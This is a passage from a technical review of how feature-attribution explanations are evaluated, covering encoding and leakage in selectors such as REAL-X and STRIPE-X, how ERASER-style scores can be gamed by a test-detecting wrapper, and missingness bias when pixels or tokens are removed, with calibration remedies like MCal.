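1. The network can see which features are hidden, so its expected log-likelihood is highest when it outputs P(Y = y | X_K = x_K, R = r).
2. The coin flips use neither the input nor the label. The masks are therefore MCAR even when the label counts as a variable, and R drops out of the condition, leaving P(Y = y | X_K = x_K).
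3. Every pattern has a positive probability of 2⁻ᴰ, so a sufficiently flexible network with unlimited data learns the right answer for all of them.

Retraining on an explanation method's own masks fails at the second step. A MAR rule that ignored the label would pass that step, but it might never produce some of the patterns the experimenter later wants to score.

Jethani and colleagues also used random masks in their explanation method, REAL-X. Its predictor trains on coin-flip masks, and its selector then learns to choose a small set of features from which that predictor gives the true label a high probability. For comparison, they built BASE-X, which uses the same optimisation technique but trains the two networks jointly. The table shows the results on handwritten digits.

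| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

For L2X, the evaluator did about as well as guessing the same digit every time. REAL-X leads partly because its selector optimises almost the same quantity that EVAL-X measures.

Two radiologists provided more independent evidence by ranking the four methods on 50 chest X-rays, based on whether the selected regions were sufficient to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. This supports the claim that REAL-X selects medically relevant regions, but the radiologists could not judge whether any model relied on them.

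### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues define two standards for how well a score detects encoding. A score **weakly detects** encoding if the explanations with the highest possible score never encode. It **strongly detects** encoding if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one.

ROAR fails both. In the three-coin example, the encoding rule keeps whichever of a and b the label depends on, and leaves out c. ROAR removes that coin and retrains on the other two, which provide no information about the label. Accuracy falls to chance, so the encoding rule gets the best possible score. Encoding can worsen an explanation's ROAR score, but only if the pattern helps the retrained classifier predict the label, which it does not here. Puli and colleagues conclude that FRESH also fails both. They describe it as deleting the selected features rather than masking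 them as ROAR does.

EVAL-X weakly detects encoding. It scores an explanation by the average log-likelihood of the true label given the kept values, and no explanation can score higher than the full input. An explanation matches the full input's score only if its kept values predict the label as well as all the features do, in which case the pattern of which features were kept can add no information about the label.

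This guarantee is of little use when explanations have to be short. If the encoding rule keeps a coin, that coin matches the label 90% of the time. The evaluator does not know why the rule kept it and gives the matching label a probability of only 0.7. With natural logarithms, the score is

0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 = −0.44.

A rule that always shows c scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The encoding rule therefore scores higher than this rule, which does not encode, so EVAL-X is not a strong detector. Puli and colleagues prove that no explanation limited to one coin can score higher than −0.44. The highest score for a one-coin rule without encoding is −0.61, which always showing a achieves, for example.

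The guarantee also requires the score to be log-likelihood. If the experimenter measures accuracy instead, the encoding rule scores 90%, the same as the full input. Puli and colleagues found such ties in their simulations for accuracy and AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Jethani and colleagues reported these two measures.

### A penalty for encoding

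To obtain a strong detector, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × E[I(E_K; Y | X_K = x_K)].

E_K equals 1 if the rule would keep exactly the features K, and 0 otherwise. The mutual information I measures how much information E_K adds about the label beyond what the kept values provide. It is zero on average if and only if the rule does not encode.

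Suppose the encoding rule has kept a, and a = 1. If H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability p, the dependence is

H(0.7) − ½[H(0.9) + H(0.5)] = 0.88 − ½(0.47 + 1) ≈ 0.15 bits,

or 0.10 in the natural units of the EVAL-X score. The other cases give the same value by symmetry. The last column uses α = 20, the value in all of Puli and colleagues' experiments.

| What the explanation shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
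|---|---|---|---|
| c and the coin it indicates | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the coin that c indicates | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

An explanation that does not encode cannot score below a prediction that ignores the input, which scores −0.69 for a label with two equally likely values. A STRIPE-X score below this baseline is therefore a sign of encoding, provided the estimates are accurate.

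An explanation can score above this limit and still encode. For each pair of an encoding and a non-encoding explanation, the theorem guarantees that some α is large enough to rank them correctly, but the α required depends on how much the rule encodes. Suppose a rule shows c and the coin it indicates, but leaves out c for a random 1% of inputs. This rule encodes, but the average dependence is so small that its STRIPE-X score with α = 20 is still −0.33, far above the score for always showing c. Ranking it last would take an α of more than 60,000. This leniency seems reasonable because the rule hides very little, but it means that no fixed α meets the strong standard for every rule.

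Puli and colleagues also tested the scores on images made of four patches, two of colour and two showing a cat or dog. The colour determined which picture supplied the label.

| Explanation | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the picture it indicates | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower picture | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Position-based encoding | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
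| Prediction-based encoding | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Marginal encoding | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

Higher is better in every column. ROAR gave two encoding explanations the same score as the best explanation, and EVAL-X ranked both above the fixed picture. STRIPE-X ranked all three encoding explanations last.

They then applied STRIPE-X to explanations that Llama 3 wrote for film reviews. These explanations usually left out the sentence that determined which adjective described the film. They kept the 8,136 reviews with the five most common selections and fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 to estimate the two parts of the score. The EVAL-X score was −0.497, which alone would not have indicated a problem. But the dependence was 0.114, so STRIPE-X was −2.78, far below the limit of −0.69.

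### Does REAL-X encode?

Researchers disagree about whether REAL-X avoids leakage. Ellinson and colleagues list it among the methods that do, and in their tests it always kept the switch feature. But when Puli and colleagues required it to keep a single patch of each cat-and-dog image, it reproduced the marginal encoding rule on the whole dataset.

The two findings are compatible. Because REAL-X's predictor is trained on random masks, it cannot learn what the selector's patterns mean, so the selector gains by including the switch if there is room for it. But the selector still has access to the full input. If it may keep only one coin, it can use c to choose which coin to keep and leave c out, so random masks do not make its rule MAR.

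Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, found leakage in REAL-X with a different test. They used ten binary features and a label equal to (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … + x₉x₁₀)². Because they knew every probability, they could closely approximate the lowest error possible without leakage for each number of kept features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and a fourth method, TabNet, all had errors below this limit. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features, although the label depends on all ten.

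Their theory is the closest published counterpart to the argument that MAR rules cannot encode. They define label leakage essentially as Puli and colleagues define encoding, and add feature leakage, in which the selection pattern gives information about the removed values. They prove that a selector has neither kind of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values it keeps. This is the MAR condition, with the label counted among the hidden variables. The condition is necessary as well as sufficient because feature leakage also covers patterns that reveal irrelevant noise.

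Oosterhuis and colleagues therefore propose a selector, SUWR, that reveals features in steps, as active feature acquisition does, and never hides one again. It classified images of digits and clothing more accurately than REAL-X did from the same number of pixels or patches. REAL-X did worse even than a method that keeps the same pixels in every image, and they suspect this was due to overfitting. To guarantee that its selections don't leak information, SUWR must make its first choice before seeing any of the input. If an explanation may contain only one feature, and every combination of values can occur, a selector without leakage cannot adapt its choice to the input.

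They conjecture that when every combination can occur, this procedure covers all selectors without leakage. A different rule, for three coins arranged in a circle, is a counterexample. Unless all three coins agree, exactly one 1 is followed clockwise by a 0, and the rule keeps those two coins. If all three agree, it keeps them all. Each selection depends only on the coins it keeps, so the rule is MAR. But no coin belongs to every pair the rule can keep, so a procedure that must choose its first coin before seeing any values cannot reproduce the rule.

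### Gaming the scores

Many evaluations of language models avoid a separate evaluator and run the original model on partial text. The ERASER benchmark popularised two such scores. Let f give the model's probability for the label it predicted from the full text:

- **Comprehensiveness** is f(full text) − f(text without the highlighted words).
- **Sufficiency** is f(highlighted words alone) − f(full text).

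Masking "superb" lowered the probability that a film review was positive from 0.90 to 0.45, so the comprehensiveness of that one-word explanation was 0.45. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the definition of sufficiency used here, in which higher is better. The original definition has the opposite sign.

A fixed model normally cannot learn what removal patterns mean. Hsia and colleagues made this possible by adding a detector that recognises whether the input is a full text, the highlighted words alone, or the remainder. Full texts go to the original model. Otherwise, the combined system gives the corresponding label a probability of 1 for highlighted words and 0 for remainders. With a perfect detector, the two scores would add up to 1, the highest possible total.

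On a set of film reviews, the manipulation raised the comprehensiveness of explanations based on attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations for full reviews. Even the score for randomly highlighted words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above LIME's 0.38 without manipulation. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the sum of LIME's two scores rose from 0.16 to 1.00. Sufficiency rose less on the film reviews because the original model was already 86% confident, on average, when it received only the highlighted words.

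The manipulated scores accurately describe how the altered model responds to partial texts, but they don't measure how it handles complete ones. Hsia and colleagues conclude that neither score is suitable as a benchmark that researchers compete to optimise. Their experiment does not show that ordinary models produce misleading scores, since nobody trains those models to recognise the test.

Hsia and colleagues gamed EVAL-X without altering any model. Their first method takes the predicted label and highlights the words in the review that are most typical of that label in the training data. The original model classified 92.5% of reviews correctly. EVAL-X classified 83.7% correctly from ten such words and 92.4% from 100. Hsia and colleagues count a drop of more than ten percentage points as detection, so EVAL-X detected neither explanation.

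Their second method searches for a word that makes EVAL-X output the predicted label. With access to EVAL-X, a single word is enough to match the original accuracy exactly. Without access, they trained four imitations of it and combined their votes, and the resulting explanations passed when they contained at least 50 words.

These results do not contradict the proof of weak detection, because the proof concerns exact log-likelihoods and Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy and AUROC. The selected words often do suggest the right label. The method is flawed because it chose them to fit a prediction the model had already made, even if they had nothing to do with how the model made that prediction.

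Comprehensiveness and sufficiency remain in common use. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, calls them widely adopted. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies them to language models after pruning attention layers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses both to compare explanations made of single words, pairs of words and pairs of longer phrases, masking the same number of tokens for each to keep the comparison fair. Researchers differ in whether they delete words or mask them. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) found only a handful of studies that compare the two approaches, each on a single type of model.

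### Patterns the evaluator has hardly seen

The proof that EVAL-X learns the right probabilities assumes unlimited data. If a fair coin flip decides whether each pixel stays visible, a mask for a digit image keeps 392 of the 784 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14. In practice, the evaluator never trains on an image with one visible pixel. It was therefore extrapolating when it reached 11.4% accuracy on L2X's one-pixel explanations, although that figure is probably correct.

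The masks do not have to come from fair coin flips. An experimenter could instead draw the number of visible features at random, from one to all of them, and then choose that many features at random. The masks would still be MCAR, and short explanations would no longer be off-distribution for the evaluator.

Jethani and colleagues checked the accuracy of EVAL-X on their artificial data, where 11 features allow 2,048 patterns. They trained a separate model for every pattern and compared the results. EVAL-X gave slightly lower AUROC values, for example 0.774 instead of 0.798 for REAL-X on the first dataset. They report the same trend among the methods, but L2X and INVASE swapped ranks on that dataset. The check also provides little evidence about EVAL-X's accuracy on images, which have far too many patterns to train a model for each.

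Even small errors can matter, because an explanation method may select the inputs that trigger them. Puli and colleagues give an extreme example in which the label depends on two coins and two other features are pure noise. Suppose the evaluator wrongly predicts 1 whenever it receives only the first noise feature, and 0 whenever it receives only the second. A method that shows the first when the label is 1 and the second when the label is 0 gets a perfect score. Puli and colleagues also blame estimation error for a result in the later clinical study by Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, where partial retinal photographs scored higher than complete ones.

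### Labels from the data or from the model

An evaluator trained on recorded labels estimates the best prediction of the label from the kept features, and this prediction depends only on the data. If a hospital's model relies on a scanner's serial number that is unrelated to the disease, an explanation that highlights the serial number will score poorly, even though it is correct.

If the experimenter instead draws the training labels from the model's output probabilities, the evaluator learns the model's average output given the kept features. This is conditional replacement without a generative model, and it can still give credit to features the model never uses.

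Recent work on surrogates, models that stand in for the one under study, gives further reason to distinguish the two targets. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted simple surrogates to neural networks that predict numerical values. Some surrogates closely reproduced a network's outputs but missed the improvements that made the network better than simpler models. In several cases, they predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained directly on that data. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examined whether open language models can explain closed ones and found that a surrogate can match another model's predictions without giving the same importance to each part of the input.

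## Blank pixels, mask tokens and generated replacements

A separate evaluator such as EVAL-X learns to treat blanks as missing data, but it is not the model under study. To learn about that model, an experimenter has to run it on inputs with gaps. Choosing the gaps at random makes the removal rule MCAR, which prevents encoding, but the model still cannot distinguish a gap from image content. A network trained only on complete photographs may treat a black square as part of the scene. Its predictions then shift systematically for reasons unrelated to the missing pixels, an effect called missingness bias.

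### Black squares and crossword puzzles

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out patches of 16 × 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and tested ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which processes an image by sliding small filters across it. When they removed a random half of each photograph, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". The network labelled a flatworm with scattered patches missing as a crossword puzzle, which fits the black squares but not the visible parts of the worm.

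Predictions also flipped quickly when the least relevant patches were removed first. By the time a quarter of the image was missing, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones. Filling the patches with the average colour, a random colour or random noise gave similar results.

Even more oddly, *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi) found that ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over all levels of removal, was 34% when the most important patches were blacked out first but only 18% when the order was random. Important patches tend to lie next to each other, so blacking them out first leaves fewer scattered squares and makes the image look less like a maze.

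### Measuring the bias

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class before and after random removal. Let p(c) be the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) the share after removal. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

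D_KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_c q(c) ln[q(c) / p(c)].

Suppose a model finds tumours in half of complete brain scans, but calls 90% of the scans healthy once patches are missing. The bias is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. Jain and colleagues instead reported the entropy of the predicted classes. If the predictions on complete inputs are spread evenly over C classes, as they roughly are for ImageNet, the bias is ln C minus that entropy.

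The measure counts only class totals, so it can miss serious faults. A model that responded to gaps by guessing "tumour" or "healthy" at random would score zero in this example.

It can also show bias in a perfect model. If 60% of patients are healthy and the whole scan is missing, the best guess is always "healthy", and the bias is ln(1/0.6) = 0.51. Averaging the predicted probabilities instead of counting the top class would avoid this second problem, because under an MCAR rule the correct probabilities have the same average before and after removal.

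### Explanations no better than random

For images, LIME removes random sets of patches, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which patches remained. Its coefficients are the patches' importance scores.

Jain and colleagues repeated this with eight fill colours. For ResNet-50, the most important patches under one colour overlapped with those under another only slightly more than randomly selected patches would.

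They then removed the top-ranked patches and counted how many predictions changed. They compared four rankings: the model's own LIME explanation, one from the same architecture trained with another random seed, one from a different architecture, and a random ranking. On ResNet-50, predictions changed at about the same rate under all four. Black patches changed the predictions wherever they were placed, so the test could not have identified a good explanation, and its result does not prove that the LIME explanations were worthless. When the researchers retrained ResNet-50 with a random half of the patches missing from its training images, removing the patches ranked highest by its own explanation changed more predictions than using the other three rankings.

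### Dropping image tokens

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. Its attention layers can process any number of tokens, so an experimenter can remove patches by dropping their tokens, without choosing a fill colour.

Jain and colleagues tested a vision transformer with this procedure. Even with large parts of the image removed, it still predicted an even spread of classes and often kept its original predictions. Its own LIME explanation clearly outperformed the other three rankings. Retraining the model with missing patches changed little, so they concluded that tests on such models can use the original network.

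Part of the reduction in bias is due to the architecture, however. A vision transformer with blacked-out patches was also much less biased than ResNet-50, and dropping the tokens reduced the bias further. The explanations' perfect agreement across fill colours is not evidence either way, because dropping tokens uses no fill colour.

Dropping tokens also leaves a trace, because the remaining tokens keep their positions and so outline the gap. Dropping exactly the patches that a bird covers may leave an outline that still suggests a bird. Balasubramanian and Feizi show that the shape of a mask can reveal the class in this way.

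*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) nevertheless relies on the claim that tokens can be discarded without causing missingness bias, which is too strong as a general rule. When Sridhar and colleagues had a vision transformer ignore the missing patches of medical images, the bias fell only from 0.170 to 0.150 on chest X-rays and rose from 0.118 to 0.140 on brain scans.

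Balasubramanian and Feizi developed layer masking, a counterpart for convolutional networks. It applies the mask again at every layer, so the network computes its features from the visible region. The method fills cells just inside the gap with the average of their visible neighbours, because an abrupt change to zero would trigger edge-detecting filters. With layer masking and no retraining, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy when half of the patches were removed.

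### What stays behind when a word goes

Removing a word looks easier than removing pixels, since a sentence can simply be shorter. But deleting "not" from "The acting is not superb" does not produce a sentence with a gap. It produces a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Every way of removing a word leaves something behind:

| Method | Position and length | Grammar | What the model still receives |
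|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the word and close the gap | Later words move up and the text gets shorter | Often breaks, or forms a different sentence | No sign of a gap |
| Insert a mask, padding or unknown-word token | Unchanged | The slot remains, but no word fills it | A marker that other words can attend to |
| Set the word's vector to zero | Unchanged | The slot remains, but no word fills it | A vector unlike that of any real word |
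| Block attention to the word in every layer | Other words keep their positions | As with deletion | A jump in the position numbers |
| Insert a word from another text | Unchanged | Usually breaks | Unrelated content |
| Insert a word predicted from the context | Unchanged | Usually survives | Content that may resemble the original |

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways of removing tokens from the input to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models they had trained to classify text. They used one dataset of film reviews and another for judging whether one sentence follows from another. For every method, they removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, so they attributed differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar each kind of gap was to the model.

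Blocked attention and the mask token did best. Zeroed vectors were up to 10.45 percentage points worse than the mask token on the film reviews, and deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than blocked attention. Averaging over predicted words, which should produce the most natural text, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

The mask token's success probably depends on the model. BERT is first trained largely to predict masked words, so the token is in its training data even if it never appears in the later training as a classifier. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar a replacement is, because a replacement that gives information about the missing word would also raise accuracy.

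### Removing context from large language models

Most current language models generate text from left to right and were never trained on a mask token. Researchers disagree about whether to use one anyway. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) masks "green" in "He is a green hand" and claims that this introduces no off-distribution artefacts. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, reject masking for such models because it leads to degenerate outputs. The claim that masking introduces no artefacts would need to be checked for every model, since markers absent from training caused trouble for ResNet-50.

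Basu and Chakraborty compared deletion with retrieval infill, which replaces the removed words with words sampled from other examples, excluding any that indicate a label. In their illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, and an explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words leaves "gorgeous seductive", which gets 0.72. Retrieval infill produces "gorgeous a seductive an", which gets 0.61. An empty review gets 0.50, so the same explanation preserves 79% of the signal under deletion and 39% under retrieval infill.

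Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets. Each explanation's score was the percentage of random word selections of the same size that it beat. For one Llama model on a sentence-comparison task, attention-based explanations scored 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under infill. The order reversed for the same model on long film reviews, with 71.3% under deletion and 91.8% under infill, perhaps because deleting most of a long review leaves a badly damaged text. Switching between deletion and infill moved 5 of 28 attention-based results across the threshold they treat as positive evidence.

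They describe retrieval infill as an in-distribution alternative. It preserves length, but the infill "gorgeous a seductive an" is hardly normal English. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also uses replacement, notes that many researchers do so to keep length stable, and warns that scores are comparable only if the removal method is identical.

**Blocking attention.** According to *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026), blocking a token for every attention head in every layer gives the remaining tokens the same internal states as deleting it and keeping their original position numbers. This is the same operation as dropping an image token.

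A narrower attention block only approximates removal. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates the effect of removing a reasoning step by stopping the token under study from attending to it. But the model has already used the removed step in computing later ones. If a model writes "x = 4", then "so 2x = 8", then the answer, blocking attention from the answer to "x = 4" does not remove the influence of "x = 4" on the internal states of the second step. The paper acknowledges that it neglects these indirect effects.

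Zeroing word vectors raises a similar choice, between letting the model recalculate its attention after the removal and holding the original attention fixed. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of test. Holding attention fixed isolates the effect of losing the missing words' content, whereas recalculating it also includes the effect of attention shifting to other words.

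Huang and Chan also found a flaw in two existing metrics that keep each word with a probability equal to its importance score. If an explanation method's scores average 0.6, the metrics keep about 60% of the words, and if another's average 0.3, they keep about 30%. The first method can therefore appear better at preserving the output just because more text remains. To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that the expected number of words kept is equal across methods.

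**Facts learned in training.** A language model may still answer correctly after the relevant passage is removed, because the model learned the fact in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that this limits what removal scores can show, since models continue to produce plausible text from memory. A small effect then correctly indicates that this answer did not need the passage, but it does not show that the model ignored the passage when it was present.

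*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tries to separate the two sources. It removes each of k passages in turn, measures the fall in the log-probability of the response, and discards negative values. A passage counts as a source if it accounts for at least 1/k of the total fall. Otherwise, the method credits the model's own knowledge. Because the shares are relative, a passage can receive all of the credit even if removing it barely changes the probability of the response. This happens, for example, if removing one passage lowers the log-probability by 0.001 and removing the others has no effect.

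Deletion also leaves little for a model to notice. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models received an original document and a shortened copy and had to list what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, scored only 69.6% on F1, a combined measure of false alarms and omissions. Models have improved greatly since then, but in most removal tests they have no original to compare with.

### Training on masked text

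Hase and colleagues argue that when a fixed model's confidence drops after an experimenter replaces words in its input, the replacement unambiguously caused the drop. They are responding to a common objection to off-distribution inputs, that it is unclear whether lost information or unfamiliarity caused the drop.

Their own objection concerns what people expect to learn from an explanation. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with a mask token. Every explanation then compares the prediction with the model's output for a lone mask token. The training data never included that input, so the output depends largely on the model's random starting weights and other incidental settings. Readers would assume, partly wrongly, that the explanation describes what the model learned from data.

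To address this, they also train on incomplete inputs. For each example in a batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. EVAL-X also uses random masks in training, but here the network trained on them is the one that performs the task.

Training this way lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. Accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared.

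Explanations then scored worse on the usual measures. On BoolQ, removing the most important words that a random search could find lowered confidence by 55.8 points in a standard model and 31.6 points in the model trained on masked text. Hase and colleagues infer that unfamiliar gaps make it easier to find words whose removal sends confidence to an extreme. Some of those words' apparent importance must therefore have come from the gaps.

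As with ROAR, the experimenter then tests a different model. This is not a problem for a developer who trains the network this way before releasing it, but an auditor examining an existing system cannot assume that a retrained copy relies on the same words.

### Averaging over substitute words

Another approach leaves the model alone and replaces the missing word with likely alternatives. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, ask BERT which words could fill the gap, run the classifier with each of them, and average the results:

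p(y | x without word i) = Σ_w p(y | w in position i) × p(w | the other words).

This is conditional replacement with a language model supplying the probabilities. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, so the program skips words with a probability below 0.00001. To remove two words, it predicts one from the remaining text, inserts the prediction, and then predicts the other.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the benefit with "It's also, clearly, great fun." The classifier gives this sentence a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers the probability to 0.890, so the comma appears to matter. Replacing it with "a" gives 0.977. They measure importance by the change in log₂ odds, which is 2.5 for the padding token and 0.1 for "a".

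On 500 film-review sentences, words that human annotators had marked as neutral received an average importance of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with padding. In another test, the researchers replaced up to 20% of the words in order of importance and averaged the classifier's confidence along the way. The method scored 0.497, compared with 0.528 for padding and 0.517 for the unknown-word token (lower is better). This test somewhat favours the method because it also used replacements from BERT.

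They stopped at 20% because BERT's predictions get worse as more of the sentence disappears. Hase and colleagues removed between 20% and 80%, which may be why averaging did so badly in their comparison.

### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheaper remedy, MCal, which changes neither the input nor the network. It takes the network's raw class scores z and applies an affine correction, a linear transformation plus a constant:

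R(z) = Wz + b.

For m classes, W is an m × m table of numbers and b a list of m. The four classes of their brain-scan dataset require only 20 numbers. To find them, the program removes random parts of many inputs and minimises

E[cross-entropy(R(f(x̃)), class predicted for x)].

The corrected output on the incomplete input should thus match the class the network chose for the complete input, regardless of the true label. They recommend a separate correction for each removal rate because the bias grows with the amount removed.

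They tested MCal with a vision transformer on medical images, Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions, and the decision-tree method XGBoost on tables of patient data. The table shows the KL measure of missingness bias, averaged over removal rates. "Replacement" means using average colours for images, deletion instead of an unknown-word string for text, and column means for tables. "Retraining" means fine-tuning the model on inputs with a random half of their parts missing.

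| Dataset | No correction | Replacement | Retraining | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.0267 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.0219 | 0.0043 |
| Exam questions (MedQA) | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.0009 |
| Exam questions (MedMCQA) | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.0090 |
| Patient records (PhysioNet) | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.0050 |
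| Breast cancer records | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.00002 |
| Fetal heart-rate records | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.0034 |

MCal had the lowest bias on seven datasets, and retraining had the lowest on one. Replacement increased bias on five of the eight. The replacement figures for patient data are hard to interpret because Sridhar and colleagues report using column means as the fill in both the replacement and uncorrected tests, yet the results differ.

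The comparison with retraining is uneven because MCal used a different correction for each removal rate, while the retrained model was trained at one rate and tested at all of them. Sridhar and colleagues report that a single correction for all rates typically does worse than retraining.

### Is the bias superficial?

Sridhar and colleagues conclude from these results that missingness bias is often a superficial artefact of the outputs rather than a deep flaw in how the network represents its input. Whether this is true depends on what information the scores retain.

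Suppose half of all scans show a tumour. With patches missing, a network assigns a tumour probability of 0.3 to every scan with a tumour and 0.1 to every scan without one. It classifies them all as healthy, so the KL bias is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. But the scores separate the two groups perfectly. Adding 1.5 to the log-odds changes 0.3 to 0.66 and 0.1 to 0.33, which makes every prediction correct, so the bias is superficial in this case. If the network had assigned 0.2 to every scan, no correction of the outputs could tell the groups apart.

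Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, provide a formula that separates these cases. Let f_K be the model's output when only the features K remain, and v(K) the improvement in its average log-likelihood compared with removing everything. Then

v(K) = baseline bias + I(f_K; Y) − calibration error.

The baseline bias is the divergence between the true class frequencies and the prediction with everything removed. The calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies. The middle term is the information the output contains about the label, and no later correction can increase it.

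ReCalX divides the scores by a constant chosen for each level of removal. This reduces the calibration error but leaves the information and the top class unchanged. It therefore cannot affect the KL measure of missingness bias, which counts only the top class. Ordinary temperature scaling also divides the scores by a constant, so it cannot affect this measure either, and MCal was certain to get better results.

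MCal can change the top class, and Sridhar and colleagues report that it improved accuracy at every removal rate. This is better evidence than the KL figures because the network's scores must have contained usable information that its uncorrected predictions did not use. At least part of the bias was therefore superficial. Measuring how much would require comparing the corrected accuracy with that of a network retrained for the same removal rate. Any remaining gap would reflect information in the visible parts that the original network failed to extract.

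A further difficulty is that MCal is trained to reproduce the prediction for the complete scan even when the removed patches contained the tumour. It does not always succeed, nor does it need to. With enough data and a flexible enough correction, minimising cross-entropy gives the probability that the complete scan would have been classified as showing a tumour, given the scores for the incomplete one. If evidence is lost and the scores reflect this, the corrected confidence falls, as it should.

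The correction can introduce a new error when the scores do not reflect whether the tumour is still visible. Suppose 125 incomplete scans receive the same scores, leaning towards "healthy". In 80 of them, the tumour is visible and only the margins are black. In another 20, the tumour itself is black, and the remaining 25 are from healthy patients. The network had classified all 125 complete scans correctly, so the corrected tumour probability is 100/125 = 0.8. The correction stops the removal test from wrongly indicating that the margins matter, but blacking out the tumour now also leaves the prediction at "tumour", so the test wrongly indicates that the tumour does not matter.

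One of Sridhar and colleagues' results can be interpreted this way. After calibration, removing the patches that LIME or SHAP ranked highest changed the model's confidence less than before. They count this as greater robustness. But the same quantity is comprehensiveness, for which a larger change usually indicates a good explanation, and concealed evidence would produce a smaller one. A direct test would use scans on which a radiologist has outlined the tumour. A sound correction should leave the prediction unchanged when the margins are hidden and lower it when the tumour is hidden. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that the bias may be harder to correct in some kinds of model.

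### When a good replacement undoes the removal

Generated replacements can bring back the removed content, as a perfect imputation would. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a photograph of a dog with its snout masked out. A generative model filling the gap may well draw another snout, since that is the most likely completion. The test then suggests that the snout was unimportant.

For words, the size of this effect can be calculated. Let p₀ be the probability that the generator gives to the original word. Whenever it draws that word, the output does not change at all. The expected change is therefore

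E[f(x) − f(x̃)] = (1 − p₀) × (average change when the generator draws a different word).

Suppose replacing "superb" in the film review with a different word lowers the probability of a positive verdict by 0.45 on average. If the generator gives "superb" a probability p₀ of 0.1, the measured effect is about 0.41. If earlier sentences make the word so predictable that p₀ is 0.8, the effect is 0.09, although the classifier has not changed. The effect shrinks further if the generator also favors synonyms such as "excellent".

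This complicates the finding that Kim and colleagues' method gave neutral words low scores. Many neutral words, such as "the" and "of", are also easy to predict, so the method would give them low scores even if the classifier relied on them.

Less predictable replacements avoid the problem but bring back missingness bias. Blurring is a compromise that leaves large objects visible and has some of both faults. Jain and colleagues found that blurring patches instead of blacking them out reduced the bias in ResNet-50 but did not remove it. Noisy linear filling is a similar compromise because it continues the surrounding colours into the gap.

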